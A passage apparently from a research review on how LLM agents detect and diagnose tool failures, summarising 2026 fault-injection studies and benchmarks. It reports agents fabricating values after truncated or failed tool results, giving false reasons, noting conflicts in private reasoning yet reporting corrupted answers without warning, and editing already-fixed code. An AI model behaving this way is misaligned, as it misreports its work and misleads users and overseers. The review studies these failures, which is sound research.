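An action taken in the wrong state may not produce an error. Agents have damaged live systems that they mistook for test systems. A customer list with missing entries may look complete, and the agent could then blame its own query when the totals don't match.

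These states can also change without the agent doing anything. A login can expire, or a colleague working in the same folder can switch to another branch. Some harnesses start a new shell for every command, so each call starts in the original folder even if the previous call changed it. An agent that doesn't know this is much like a pilot who misses an automatic mode change.

### How far the comparison goes

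Hidden state and weak feedback are properties of the system, so they can mislead a language model as well as a person. But nothing in the website run changed by itself. The agent most resembles the pilots who entered a target without activating a mode, because both believed an instruction had taken effect when it hadn't. Both also discovered the mistake late, the agent only when a later action failed.

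Explanations based on human attention are less likely to apply to agents. A person can fail to look at a pink screen, whereas a model receives its prompt at every step. The model may still give too little weight to a line that reports the current folder, but that would be a different weakness and might need a different remedy. A model also can't feel muscle tension, so the pedal's success isn't evidence that a text reminder would work equally well.

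Habit is a less certain explanation, a guess based on similar behaviour. A model may have learned from its training text that people change folder and then start work, and it may continue that sequence without checking, like the driver who forgets the fish store. In people, experience does not necessarily prevent mode errors. Expert vi users made slightly more of them than beginners, though the difference could have been due to chance. Sellen and colleagues suggest that experts could be careless because they corrected mistakes quickly, but an agent that writes a whole site before its first check has much more to correct.

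Zhao and colleagues did not vary what their agents could see, so their trace shows that an agent can make this kind of error, but not that better feedback would prevent it. To test that directly, researchers could give agents the same tasks with and without the current folder printed beside each result, and compare how long the agents worked in the wrong folder.

In the meantime, an agent can copy the experts' habit of pressing Escape by printing its working directory before it writes anything. It can also avoid relying on the mode. Changing folder works like the latching pedal, because the setting persists until another command changes it. Git also accepts the folder's full path as part of each command. This is closer to holding the pedal down, because the choice of folder ends with the command, so the agent would have no earlier setting to remember. If the agent had named the folder this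 way at step 6 and read Git's output, it would probably have found the mistake 17 steps sooner. A full path to the wrong repository would still cause no error, but anyone reading the trace could at least see where the work was going.

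## Noticing that a tool has failed

An agent has to notice a failure before it can look for the cause. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder saw no error message until step 23. Two studies from late 2026 measured how often agents notice a fault and what happens when they miss it. Both used fault injection, which means breaking a tool on purpose at a known point.

### Loud and quiet failures

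In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six language models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, including a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. The Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families were each represented by a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it acts, and an "instruct" model, which skips that step.

Each of the 1,920 trials either ran normally or was set up to include one fault. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters all produced an error message, and Kraishan calls these faults loud. In the quiet fault, the call succeeded but returned a corrupted value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

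A separate language model then read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model wasn't told which trials contained a fault. Kraishan also coded 92 trials by hand, and the model's judgments matched the hand coding 85.9% of the time.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a clean run |
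|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit fault, compared with 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. The three explicit faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of a result. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and corrupted values, because both usually occurred at the second step.

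Zhu and colleagues also found silent faults harder to recover from. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even larger difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They asked for values that only a tool could supply and made every tool result unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for not giving one. When the result had an error status, the model never answered dishonestly under their main prompt. When the status was "ok" but a placeholder had replaced the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest.

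### Alarms when nothing is wrong

Agents in Kraishan's study also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the tool call had succeeded. Without this baseline, an agent that reported a problem every time would appear to detect faults perfectly. The baseline excludes trials in which the simulated system produced an error of its own, such as a rejected login, because agents were right to report those errors. They reported 90% of them.

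Some of the apparent detections of corrupted values were therefore probably false alarms. If the agents would have raised an unfounded concern in 26.8% of the corrupted trials anyway, they must have caught the corruption in about 44% of the remaining trials to reach 58.8%. The same correction lowers the figure for explicit faults only from 91% to 88%.

Agents also report problems when a tool's output is correct, which limits what a person can learn by watching their messages. They are only 2.2 times as likely to report a problem after a corrupted value as after a correct one. If a tool returns bad values 10% of the time, a report raises the probability that a value is bad to about 20%, and the absence of a report lowers it to about 6%.

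### Reasoning models

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its sibling on the same task and fault. Across 450 pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often.

Much of the gap between reasoning models and their non-reasoning siblings comes from Qwen, whose reasoning model noticed tool failures 16.6 points less often than its sibling. The gap was 6.2 points for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The Claude gap disappeared under another reasonable analysis, and the DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs are too few to support a general conclusion about reasoning models.

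The method also counts an agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it as one that missed it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can do this. The study corrupted the results of web searches, calculations and document summaries for 14 models. When two Qwen reasoning models gave a corrupted calculation as their answer, their private reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88% and 96% of runs, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Some of those conflicts concerned only rounding or formatting, but a model that wrote down the correct value before reporting the wrong one had probably noticed the discrepancy. Across the search and calculation tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that used corrupted content included a warning to the user.

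### Recovery and chance

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of each simulated system with the state the same model had reached on a fault-free run. This avoids blaming the fault when the model couldn't do the task anyway. But two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, with a range of 41.7% to 84.4% across models.

A match rate of 59.6% after a timeout is close to what chance variation would produce. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, which fell to 39.9%. Kraishan attributes this to retries being unable to restore a missing tool, although the paper also says calls made after a fault behave normally.

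Corrupted values can do harm even in trials that count toward their 60.4% recovery rate. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the customer, the trial still counts as a recovery because the account itself ends in the right state.

It is unclear how much noticing a problem helps agents recover. They recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Corrupted values distort this comparison because they are hard to notice and easy to "recover" from. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed did recover more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

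### Asking agents to check

Kraishan found no clear improvement in detection from adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the Claude instruct model and 2.5 points for the Claude reasoning model, both well within the range of chance. Detection of corrupted values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

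This was one instruction tested on one pair of models, and other studies found some benefit. In *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of silent tool errors, a short warning helped models spot a faulty calculator's mistakes. Kraishan notes that those models only had to accept or reject a single output, whereas an agent must notice a problem while carrying out a longer plan. But Yang and colleagues also saw a modest improvement in agents instructed to verify conflicting results with more tool calls. The instruction reduced the use of corrupted search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, and of corrupted calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%.

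Sethi and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction. Before answering, the model had to write a line marking the retrieval OK or FAILED, and the prompt listed what counted as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, compared with 6.5% under a general instruction to verify the result. They think the line works because it gives the model an alternative to answering. But every result in their test was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The test therefore didn't measure how often the line would lead a model to reject good data.

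### Confident wrong answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines the answers agents give after a fault. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, has real files with real permissions, working databases, a restricted command line and a local web server. It contains nine types of fault and 30 tasks, each with a second route to the answer. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

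A language model compared each final answer with the known correct one. A "fabricated" answer states a wrong or unsupported value as fact. An honest failure gives no result or reports that the data was unavailable.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
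| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Every agent fabricated most often when its data was truncated. In one run, an agent received only half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. It added the rows it had correctly, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for this. Even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in only 5.5% of all its runs, did so in 27.2% of those with truncated data. These figures may understate the effect, because truncation changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the result had only one row.

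When agents were denied permission, they mostly failed and reported that they had failed. They had little chance of doing better because the environment stopped them from changing file permissions. When a separate test allowed such changes, one model recovered far more often.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the choice of model does, but in their data fault type explains only 6.1% of the variance and model choice 3.8%. Most of the variation must come from elsewhere, such as differences between tasks.

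### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often after many retries than after few, even though retrying uses up their remaining steps. When a fault was persistent, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%.

Kaynar and colleagues attribute this to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and builds its answer on that data without retrying or flagging a problem. In 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

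But the retry figures don't show that retrying reduces fabrication. Truncated results cause no visible failure, so runs with truncated data fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. Among runs with permission and login faults, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agents retried. Agents that retried often also reached the correct answer in only 10.9% of runs, compared with 45.1% for the others.

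Repeating a call wouldn't have exposed the truncation anyway, because this fault was persistent. Counting the rows with another tool might have.

Written reasoning seems to give agents some protection. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on truncated data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Kraishan found that reasoning models notice less, but that study compared different models and coded what they said about a result, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning and graded their answers. Reasoning could make an agent more cautious without making it more likely to mention a problem.

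### The same fault with different content

A truncated result and a permission denial differ in many ways, including where in a task they can occur. To isolate the effect of content, Kaynar and colleagues broke the same call in the same 27 tasks and changed only what the agent received:

| What the agent received | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
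| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between fault types. Agents honestly reported failure about as often in both cases, but they fabricated fewer answers and gave more correct ones after a clear denial than after partial data. This is probably because a denial prompts the agent to try the second route to the answer, while partial data gives it no reason to look. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and none with a denial, but small for Llama-3.1-8B, which did so in 37% and 33%.

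Kaynar and colleagues ran every task both with and without a fault, but their main results cover only the faulted runs. Some of the fabricated answers may therefore be mistakes the agents would have made anyway. Such mistakes can't explain why fabrication more than doubled in the test that changed only the content.

### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) as a monitor that reviews the agent's work after an error appears and can suggest a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main numbers appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals and averages. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. An earlier version used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, but that model rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

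The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. On truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 truncated-data runs, the monitor never intervened because no error had appeared. The code didn't help much either, since a total based on half the rows is correct for the rows the agent received. An instruction never to fabricate also reduced fabrication overall, but on truncated data the rate rose from 38% to 40%.

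### Whether the agent could have noticed

Some corrupted values contain no clue that they are wrong. If an account balance comes back 20% too low, an agent that has never seen the balance before can't tell without another query. Kraishan's 58.8% therefore includes both faults that agents overlooked and faults they had no way to see.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) records whether an agent had received evidence against a false value before using it. One test changed the return date of a flight booking to a date before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, yet the agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026, so this isn't only a weakness of older models.

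In another test, a booking system reported that it had changed a flight when it hadn't. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged booking in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never looked at it in 57. Overlooking a contradiction is a different problem from never checking, but the final answer would be the same in both cases.

### Newer models and real services

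Most of the models in Kraishan's study and RetryRealistic are small or mid-range and well behind the best models of late 2026, but stronger models make similar mistakes. When Yang and colleagues put plausible false answers into search results, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated them about half the time.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models on a simulated catalogue that miscounted its records. Without safeguards, the models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of runs. The catalogue returned only a number, so the models could detect the fault only by making more queries.

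One such check is whether the results of two complementary queries add up to the total. Suppose a catalogue has 100 tumour samples, of which 40 passed a quality test. A query for the samples that passed and a query for those that didn't should return counts that add up to 100. If the catalogue ignores the quality filter, it returns 100 for both queries, and the sum of 200 shows that something is wrong. The check misses errors that are consistent across queries, such as always counting partial matches as well as exact ones.

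An agent may not change its answer even when a fault has been detected. In tests on seven open-weight models, Dip and colleagues gave a reviewing model the results of this check and had it advise the agent. The agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs the reviewer had flagged. In a separate test, the harness warned the agent instead. The rate of wrong answers barely fell until the prompt also allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer, and then it fell from 70.1% to 18.2%.

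The faults in these experiments are artificial, but similar ones occur in real services. Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored a filter with a slightly wrong name and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes the same fault in commercial services. These studies show that such faults exist but don't measure how often an agent would meet one in ordinary work, so the rates from fault injection can't predict how often deployed agents will go wrong.

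A task can also appear to succeed despite faults modelled on real incidents. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), wrong values from such faults spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

### From noticing to naming a cause

Neither main study measured whether agents identified the cause of a fault. Kraishan's coding counts both "that number looks odd" and a correct explanation of the fault as noticing. An agent that reads a timeout message and then rewrites a request that was already correct would also count as having noticed the fault and changed its plan. Kraishan first tried to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed it and explained it away, but the judge and the human coder disagreed too often for the distinction to be useful.

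RetryRealistic grades only the final answer, so it doesn't check whether an agent that admits failure has identified the right cause. Kaynar and colleagues tried having language models classify how each run went wrong, but two of the models chose the same category for only 67% of runs, compared with 94% agreement when they graded only the answer.

The cause of a silent fault can also be hard to assign, even with full information. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, argues that such a failure belongs to the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool. When a database ignores a misnamed filter, the agent may have misspelt the name, or the documentation may have given the wrong one. The agent receives the same inflated count in both cases. To tell which happened, it would have to compare its request with the documentation and then test whether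 the documentation is right.

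## Choosing between causes

An agent that has noticed a failure may not know what is broken, or it may know and still not take the right next step. Clearer error messages should help with the first problem but might do little for the second. Two benchmarks from June 2026, ToolBench-X and ToolMaze, provide the most detailed evidence on which problem is more common, but their results don't fully agree.

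### Five kinds of fault

Tian and colleagues built ToolBench-X from 1,106 everyday tasks, such as adding up the calories in a meal or finding a discount code that works at several shops. Each task has one exact answer and its own tools, usually four. The researchers broke working tools in one of five ways. They also ran a known recovery route for each task to make sure the answer was still reachable.

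| Fault | What goes wrong | How to reach the answer | Average accuracy of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation | Work out how the tool behaves now | 42% |
| Invocation error | Software between agent and tool drops or alters part of a correct call | Check the required inputs and rebuild the call | 26% |
| Execution failure | A correct call times out or crashes | Retry, or use another tool | 33% |
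| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected format | Extract and convert the value | 58% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or inconsistent evidence | Check each source and reconcile them | 32% |

Invocation errors are the most likely of the five to make an agent blame itself. The agent sends a correct call, but the connecting software loses an argument. The tool may then reject the call for the missing argument, which looks to the agent just like its own mistake. Agents did worst on these tasks, but accuracy doesn't measure what they thought had gone wrong. The tasks also differ from one fault to the next, which could explain some of the gap.

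The best of the 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, and Kimi-K2.6 came last with 21.2%. After the first failed tool response, agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and gave up immediately in fewer than 12%. Doubao and GPT-4o both retried often, yet GPT-4o solved only 35.9% of the tasks. Tian and colleagues infer that success depends on whether the response suits the fault. For example, a retry can help after a timeout but not when a field has been renamed.

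The retry rates are weak evidence of what agents believed had caused a failure, because the prompt told them to retry a failed tool or use another one. An agent with no idea of the cause could have retried because it was told to.

Making more tool calls didn't help much. Across the 12 models, the correlation between tool use and accuracy was only 0.33, and in almost half of the 8,130 failed runs the agent kept calling tools after the first error but never recovered. Most of GPT-4o's failures followed this pattern, whereas Doubao more often stopped early or gave an invalid answer.

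### A hint or another try

To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues used five models and 200 of the tasks, and gave each agent another attempt at any task it had failed. In one version the agent received a hint about the fault, and in the other it received ten more rounds but no hint. The agents without hints knew that their first attempt had failed and could read a record of it with the answers removed.

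Hints raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4 mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds. Faulty tools had lowered the models' accuracy by roughly 35 to 50 points, and hints recovered about 60% to 80% of that loss. Both groups had a second attempt, so luck on a retry can't explain the difference.

Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck, and that an agent can often recover once it knows which fault it faces. This may not follow, because their hints may have included the remedy as well as the diagnosis. The prompt for writing hints allowed diagnostic information "to support recovery" and ruled out only the final answer. Another prompt allowed hints that listed the fields a tool required or told the agent to convert a value. An agent told that the account number was lost and must be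 sent again has little left to work out.

The two groups also had different retry rules. Agents without a hint were told to retry each failed tool at most once, a limit that did not apply to agents with a hint. If a service needed two retries, an agent that followed this limit would have given up too soon.

The experiment still shows that in most of these failures the agents could make the right calls, since they did so after a hint. It does not show whether they had initially not known the cause or not known the remedy. A label that named only the type of fault would help to separate the two. The prompts include a place for such a label, but the paper reports no results for it.

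*Bench2Robust* (2026) leaves the same question open, because it gave agents structured information to help them recover. That information raised their performance on faulty shopping tasks by 16.8 points. Agents trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, kept a gain of 6.3 points without it, so agents can learn part of this skill.

### The same tasks with four faults

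ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison between faults because it applies each one to the same 400 tasks. Its 270 tools simulate real services, such as looking up a share price or booking a flight. A quarter of the tasks have only one route to the goal, and the rest have alternatives, from a single substitute tool to several combinations of tools.

Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults. Each fault is either explicit or silent, and either transient or persistent. Transient faults clear after the first call.

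Besides task success, Zhu and colleagues measured the recovery rate, which is the share of agents meeting a fault that retried, switched tools or stopped as the situation required. They also measured the cost of recovery. For a successful run, this is

$$\text{cost} = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}$$

where c is the number of calls the agent made from the fault to the end of the task, and c* is the smallest number possible. An agent that makes eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. A failed run has a cost of 1. None of these measures records what the agent thought had gone wrong.

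The researchers tested nine models with a standard prompt that didn't mention faults, and again with a prompt that warned about them. The table shows success rates for three of the models, first with the standard prompt and then with the warning.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompt only) | 77.00% | 71.25% | 56.50% |
| Explicit, transient | 49.00% → 75.50% | 59.75% → 65.25% | 36.50% → 44.25% |
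| Explicit, persistent | 27.00% → 39.50% | 30.00% → 42.50% | 22.75% → 25.25% |
| Silent, transient | 5.75% → 27.75% | 6.75% → 43.25% | 9.50% → 9.25% |
| Silent, persistent | 6.00% → 25.25% | 9.00% → 34.00% | 7.25% → 9.00% |

Silent faults were by far the hardest to recover from. Even with the warning, the nine models' average recovery rate was 54 points lower for silent transient faults than for explicit ones. The gap was smaller for persistent faults, at 21 points, mainly because agents seldom recovered from the explicit ones either.

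The results for explicit transient faults suggest that diagnosis isn't the main bottleneck. The tools returned errors such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and "Resource Temporarily Locked", and the agent only had to repeat the call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only 49% of these tasks, compared with 77% when the tools worked. A general warning that didn't identify the fault raised its success rate to 75.5%. Some messages, such as "Internal Server Error", were less clear, but Sonnet often seems to have had enough information and not used it.

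### Why a warning helped

The warning helped Gemini 3.1 Pro most with silent transient faults, raising its success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%. In Kraishan's study, however, the instruction to check results did not clearly improve detection. The most likely reason is that ToolMaze's false values were much easier to spot than Kraishan's corrupted numbers, which could look perfectly normal. The prompt that generated ToolMaze's values specified "OBVIOUS" errors that common sense could detect without any outside check. Its examples include a negative price, Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing, and a confirmed booking with no booking number.

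The instructions also differed. Kraishan's was a general request to check each result, while ToolMaze's warning listed specific things to check, such as missing fields and implausible values. It also said that other tools might do the same job and told agents to stop and report the problem if nothing worked. Kraishan measured detection, while ToolMaze counted completed tasks. Neither study varied these features one at a time. The model matters too, because ToolMaze's warning did not help MiniMax-M2.7 on silent transient faults.

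Permission to stop probably explains some of the other gains. The standard prompt told agents to complete every part of the task and didn't offer an alternative. In tasks with a single route and an explicit persistent fault, the only correct response was to stop and report the failure. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 1% of these tasks under the standard prompt and 27% with the warning. Permission to stop can't explain Gemini's gain on silent transient faults, because the agent had to call the tool again and finish the task.

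The warning might also make agents reject good data. Zhu and colleagues describe using it only in runs with a planned fault, so their results can't show how often this would happen. The risk may be considerable, given how many false alarms Kraishan's agents raised.

### Larger and newer models

Zhu and colleagues also found that recovery improved more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did. They compared six open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. Each tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of 17.85 points in success with working tools, but only 4.88 points in recovery. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that doesn't come automatically with size.

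Six models from four developers are weak evidence for a trend. The closest comparison is between two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Under the standard prompt, the smaller model succeeded in 41.5% of tasks with working tools and the larger in 42.0%. Their recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. Size made almost no difference to either measure, so the overall trend may come more from differences between developers than from the number of parameters.

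Neither benchmark seems to have published scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Later studies have used ToolMaze mainly to test remedies. Woo and colleagues did so with open models such as Llama-3.3-70B, and *Outcome Monitors* used 80 of the harder silent-fault tasks with models including Qwen 3.7 Max and MiniMax M3.

### Evidence without action

*Knowing When to Stop* examines whether coding agents act on evidence they already have. The study used 12 kinds of obstacle, such as a source folder the agents couldn't write to, and ran eight models a total of 19,371 times. For most obstacles, fixed rules marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong.

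When the obstacle required outside help, agents gathered the evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. About a third of the runs still continued to the 80-step limit. When the researchers added a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%. Agents took just as long to gather the evidence as before, so the improvement came from how they used it.

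The rules detected evidence in the tools' output, but the model may still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The requests for help are better evidence of what agents believed. A separate model rated 99.7% of 3,149 requests as fully describing the obstacle. But agents that misunderstood the problem may have been less likely to ask for help, so this figure probably overstates how often agents in general got the cause right.

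One obstacle, a damaged Python installation, resembles the invoice case because it stopped the tests from running while the agent could still edit the code. The right response was to save the patch and report it as unverified. The new tool raised the share of correct responses by 8.5 points for the group of obstacles that includes this one. The main results don't show how often an agent spoiled a patch that was already correct.

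### False reports about correct code

The most direct way to test whether agents blame themselves is to give them correct code and a test that fails for an outside reason, then count how often they rewrite the code. No one appears to have published such an experiment, either with a broken test machine or with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code.

The closest evidence comes from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 200 real bug reports whose fixes were already in the code. The agents should have left the code alone, although they could add tests or documentation. They had a working test setup and a version history in which the latest entry was the fix. The five models still made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

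The researchers then tried different instructions with two of the models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code unchanged.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

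Telling the models to reproduce the bug didn't help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both models improved when the prompt made clear that changing nothing was acceptable. Better diagnosis doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs under the third instruction and 81.0% under the fourth, yet left the code alone far more often under the fourth. These rates are approximate because another language model judged from the traces when Sonnet had recognised the fix. More reasoning made no significant difference to GPT-5.4 mini. Even when the project already had a passing test for the bug, Sonnet changed the code in 27% of cases.

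The fourth instruction also made agents more likely to leave broken code unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues tested it on 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug. Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks without the instruction and 81.3% with it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. The instruction seems to have made both models less likely to edit any code, whether or not it worked, without making them better at distinguishing working code from broken code.

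These agents accepted a false claim that they could have disproved by trying to reproduce the bug. They hadn't written the code, so they weren't blaming themselves. A broken test machine could be more misleading, because each new test run would seem to confirm that the code was wrong. The study counted edits without measuring their effects, so some of the edits may have been harmless.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested agents on code that had been rewritten without changing its behaviour. The agents sometimes blamed these harmless changes for failures. On one task, agents got stuck patching the code over and over. In another run of the same task, the agent failed the same test but kept its work, and its code passed the final evaluation.

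Some results are more encouraging. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes both the code and the tests, so either could be wrong when a test fails. Changing correct code to suit a bad test, or dropping good tests to suit bad code, accounted for less than 10% of failed cases. More often, the code passed the agent's tests, but the code and the tests both missed part of what the task required. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that models repaired code better when they could see intermediate values from the running program than when they saw only the results.

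Agents also coped well with an outdated test command in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026). The project's instructions pointed to a test folder that no longer existed, so the command found no tests and exited with an error. By the study's measure, agents recovered in 130 of 133 encounters with outdated instructions, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. This fault was probably easier to diagnose than the invoice agent's because no test had run, so nothing suggested that the patch was wrong.

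Flaky tests are harder to recognise. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models struggled to identify them from the test code, which doesn't contain enough information for some kinds of flaky test. The usual way to identify them is to run the test several times. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair agent whose developers added an extra test run before the agent starts work, to confirm that the test fails reliably.

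That check catches many flaky tests, but it would miss a wrong database address, which makes the test fail every time. To find that kind of fault, the agent needs to run a control test on the unchanged code. In *FeatureArc*, agents had run one in only 23 of the 321 cases where they dismissed a failing test.

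## How a wrong diagnosis becomes a loop

An agent that skips the control test can still recover if its next few attempts lead it to question its diagnosis. To see how often that happens, Zhao and colleagues followed 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench from the first serious mistake to the end. The runs covered 89 tasks, seven models and three harnesses, and 1,184 of them failed. A language model drafted the labels for each run, and people then read the whole run and decided the final labels.

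### Three moments in a failed run

The annotators marked three steps in each failed run. The first is the decisive error, the mistake that settles the outcome. It may not be the agent's first mistake, since agents corrected many others. The second is lock-in, the point after which the agent makes no successful correction. The third is the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message. In the run where the agent put a website in the wrong folder, these were steps 2, 6 and 23.

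In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half were locked in, meaning they could no longer recover, and by about step 16, half had produced a visible sign of failure. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents spent much of a typical failure working after recovery was no longer possible. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, so agents usually had little time to correct the error, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

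Lock-in is judged with knowledge of how the run ended. It shows only that the agent didn't recover, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that recovery might still have been possible. To test how well lock-in could be detected without hindsight, they had a second model read only the beginning of a run. When this model flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time. But even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 28.8% of the locked-in runs, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

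### What caused the decisive errors

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| False premise: an unchecked assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Missing knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Neglect of a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Poor execution of a reasonable plan | 8.8% |
| Environment blocker | 8.8% |
| Misread output | 4.4% |
| Evidence ignored | 4.1% |
| Action before a basic check | 3.7% |
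| Other | 0.6% |

In more than half of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they lack ability.

The 8.8% for environment blockers probably understates how often the environment was at fault. The study excluded 1,197 of its 5,040 planned runs because they ended abnormally or never finished, mostly due to infrastructure or harness problems. An environment fault that misled an agent might also count as a false premise.

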